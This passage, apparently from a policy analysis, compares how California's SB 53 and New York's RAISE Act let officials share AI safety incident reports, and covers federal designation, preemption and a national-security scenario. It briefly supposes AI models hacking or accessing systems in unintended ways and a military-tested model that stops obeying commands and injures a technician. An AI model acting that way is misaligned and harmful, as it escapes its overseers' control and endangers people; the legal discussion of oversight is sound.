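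"State agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies. Cal OES could argue that a New York department is also an agency of a state, but a developer that objected to sharing a report with New York would have the better argument, because the Legislature could easily have added other states when it added the federal government.

New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which the New York State Senate's text of the act does not define. The term easily covers another state or a federal agency, and it might also cover a foreign government. The act lists factors that could favor sharing, such as the severity of the incident, continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. California requires its officials to weigh the risks to secrecy and security, while New York lets its officials decide whether to do so.

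New York can therefore send a report to Cal OES, but Cal OES probably can't send one to New York. Cal OES could presumably still confirm by telephone that it had received a report, since the clause covers the transmission of reports, not everything officials know.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to the federal government | Allowed | Allowed |
| Incident reports to another state | Doubtful | Allowed, on the natural reading |
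| Internal-use risk summaries to anyone outside the agency | No express power | Allowed |
| Sending reports to the state's attorney general | Allowed | The office must consider it |
| Risks to secrecy and security | Officials must strongly consider them | Officials may consider them |

DIGIT must consider sharing reports with New York's attorney general, but it can decide not to, even when a report is late. Only she can sue a developer for failing to report, and a late filing may be her only evidence of a violation.

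The laws differ most on internal-use risk summaries, in which large developers describe the catastrophic risks of models they run in-house. These summaries are not on California's list of documents that officials may share. A separate provision limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know" but does not require them to work for Cal OES, so an official could argue that an FBI analyst qualifies. That is a weak basis for sharing such sensitive documents, and Cal OES will probably withhold them. If a summary revealed an unreported critical safety incident, Cal OES could ask the developer for the missing report and share that instead.

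Large developers must send the summaries to both states, and New York's DFS has the power to share them, so it could give California's attorney general a summary that Cal OES already has but probably can't show him. This might not work for an unreleased model that runs only in California, because New York's act may not cover it.

A state can exempt a report only from its own public-records law. A copy held by a federal agency is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for classified material and confidential business information but none written for AI incidents. A copy held by an agency in another state, such as Ohio, is subject to that state's law. Before sending a report, a careful agency would want a written promise of confidentiality and some understanding of how the recipient's public-records law works.

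### Illinois as a third channel

Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and it defines a critical safety incident the same way California and New York do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and finds that all five share core priorities with international approaches to frontier AI.

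A third report on the same event adds little information if it repeats the same few sentences, but it may be useful mainly as a check on the other two. If a developer reported an injury to New York within 72 hours and California's agency had received no report 15 days later, officials would discover the omission by comparing the reports they had received. Neither state requires its agency to make this comparison.

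The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that usually favors light regulation, supports the states' general approach. In its report, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is strongest for the safety frameworks that developers publish, because customers, researchers and rival companies can all read them. An incident report is confidential, so it does good only if the officials who receive it can use it or give it to someone who can.

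### A multistate platform

On 24 September, Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulation. New York is a natural place to start because its reports will go to a financial regulator.

State financial regulators already have technology that might work for sharing incident reports. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *State Examination System* describes a system that state agencies use to share information and examine companies together. This system is part of the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, and a subsidiary of the conference runs both, according to the conference's *State Financial Regulators Launch Nationwide Technology Platform to Examine Fintechs*.

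Suppose DFS used a system like this for the stolen model. DFS would receive the developer's report on 19 March, decide that other states needed it, and post it in a restricted area. Officials in Illinois, California and Ohio would get an alert and log in to read it. Nobody would have to email a confidential document, and the system could record who had opened the report.

To share reports, New York would need only its broad power to send them to other governmental entities. The office's rulemaking power also covers "sharing plans and protocols", which may authorize rules about how the office exchanges reports. But the phrase could just as well mean that developers must share their plans with the office.

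A 2008 federal statute on mortgage licensing, which Congress later broadened, also preserves the confidentiality of material in the licensing system when state and federal officials who oversee mortgages or financial services share it with each other.

The main weakness of using this system is that its protection is designed for officials who oversee financial services, and most of the people who need AI reports, including those at Cal OES, do not. In Ohio, bank examiners could read about the attack on the chemical plant, but the state's emergency managers could read about it only if the examiners passed the report on, and the federal guarantee might then no longer apply. States could solve this with confidentiality agreements, but the platform would then supply only the technology.

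It is doubtful that Cal OES can share reports with other states. If it can't, the exchange would also be one-sided, because California would receive New York's reports and contribute none of its own, even though many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California.

States may also have too little to share at first to need a common platform. If eight companies file quarterly risk summaries and a few incident reports a year, three state agencies could manage with signed agreements and encrypted files. A common platform becomes much more useful as more states join, because each pair of states would otherwise need its own agreement. The number of agreements would rise from three for three states to 1,225 for fifty.

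Giving more people access would also make a leak more likely. Trade groups had warned that thieves might steal the internal-use summaries from Cal OES, and a platform open to dozens of agencies would be a more attractive target. New York could reduce the risk by posting incident reports widely but sharing summaries only with states that have staff who can assess them.

### How a federal standard could replace state reporting

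Both laws allow for the possibility that the federal government will set up its own reporting system. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead of the state's procedure, in four steps:

1. The state agency adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not need to require any report to the state.
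2. A developer declares to the agency that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. As long as the developer meets that standard, it complies with the state's incident-reporting duty. If it fails to meet it, it violates state law.
4. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the agency revokes the designation. The agency must revoke it if the standard no longer qualifies.

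The third step could make voluntary guidance binding. Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours but sets no penalty for missing the deadline. If Cal OES designates the guidance and a developer opts in, the developer would break California law by reporting late to the federal agency.

In New York, a developer that takes this route must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. Cal OES might therefore never learn that a frontier model injured a worker in Los Angeles, and its annual summary would omit the accident. California's attorney general would also struggle to enforce a deadline for reports that the state never receives. Cal OES has no duty to designate any federal standard, so it could avoid these problems by designating only one that requires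 developers to send copies to the states.

The two states could also reach different decisions about the same federal standard. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours, so a developer might have to use the federal system for California and file directly with New York. Large developers would still owe both states their internal-use risk summaries, because a federal incident standard replaces only the duty to report incidents.

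### Whether any federal standard qualifies

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have designated a federal standard. The best known candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

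According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, so the accord addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

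However, reports under the accord go to the company's own board. The state laws require companies to tell the government about incidents, but the accord as Mascellino describes it sets no standard for doing so. It also creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

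Other federal measures come no closer:

- **Model previews.** An earlier framework asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A preview might reveal a dangerous capability, but it is not a report of something that has happened.
- **An industry regulator.** A draft executive order would have created a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if it is revived, the organization's rules might not count as a federal law, regulation or guidance document unless a federal agency adopted them.
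- **Cyber-incident reporting.** A 2022 law on critical infrastructure provides for reports to the federal government within 72 hours. But it concerns cyberattacks on the operators of that infrastructure, so it would miss the warehouse worker's broken arm.

The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October is a better candidate for designation. The state laws accept guidance, and this guidance defines a control incident more broadly than the states do in one important way, since it requires no injury. But its definition leaves out the theft of model weights by people, so on its own the definition is not equivalent to the states' four categories. A White House task force called for a disclosure process the same month. If that process sets out which incidents count, who receives the reports and what they contain, Cal OES and DIGIT may have something to designate in 2027.

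### Federal efforts to override state laws

Designation leaves the decision with the states, unlike preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same subject.

In March 2026, the White House released the federal policy framework that Trump had promised in his December 2025 executive order. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) writes that the White House is asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would preempt state AI regulations, and that two earlier attempts at preemption in Congress failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and lawmakers left preemption out of the annual defense bill that December. Trump's executive order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

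In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If such a bill took effect on 1 March 2027 and covered incident reporting, New York's reporting channel would close after two months and could not reopen until March 2030.

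A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). No state agency that receives incident reports has a comparable power.

Congress does not appear to have passed either draft as of early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one. For now, companies should assume New York's duty will begin on schedule.

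The usual argument for preemption, that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of state laws, is weaker for incident reporting than for most subjects, because a developer can send California and New York the same short report with little extra work.

A better argument for a single federal channel is that a federal agency could receive reports from every state, compare them with intelligence about foreign hackers, and warn all developers at once. CSIS finds that the core elements of the state laws are already inspiring a possible federal bill, so Congress might well include a reporting duty. The danger is that Congress might preempt the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, and the government would again depend on whatever companies chose to disclose.

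### A report that concerns national security

Suppose a developer tells Cal OES in June 2027 that a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of its best model and used a copy to disrupt a hospital in Fresno, injuring a patient. This is a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has two main things to do with the report.

California should first get the information to federal investigators, which SB 53 allows but does not require. The developer may already have called the FBI under the 24-hour rule, but only if it realized that someone else was in imminent danger. The Cybersecurity Integration Center, which runs the portal, is well placed to contact them because state law gives the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security places on it. Another possible recipient is the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence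 (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but a criminal attack on a hospital is more obviously a job for the FBI.

Cal OES could also send the report to state agencies that oversee hospitals, so they could warn other hospitals. The duty to strongly consider national security is harder to apply here, because it directs officials to consider the risks of sending a report but does not mention the risks of withholding it. A detailed description of the attack may alert the thieves that investigators have noticed them, but without a warning, a second hospital may suffer the same attack. The best compromise would probably be a short alert that describes the signs of an intrusion without naming the developer or the suspected country.

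Cal OES could not pursue a foreign intelligence service or order the developer to shut down the original model, and shutting it down would not stop the stolen copy. Once federal agencies take over, they may classify what they learn, and Cal OES staff without security clearances might never find out how the attack ended.

An accident during secret federal work would be a harder case. The definition of a catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, but the loss-of-control category does not depend on it. If a frontier model that the military was lawfully testing stopped obeying commands and injured a technician, its developer would seem to have to report the incident to California, even if classification rules prohibited it from describing the test. Federal secrecy rules would override the state reporting requirement. The developer could perhaps still file the date and one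 unclassified sentence. Cal OES would then know that somebody had been hurt, but could learn more only if federal officials chose to tell it.
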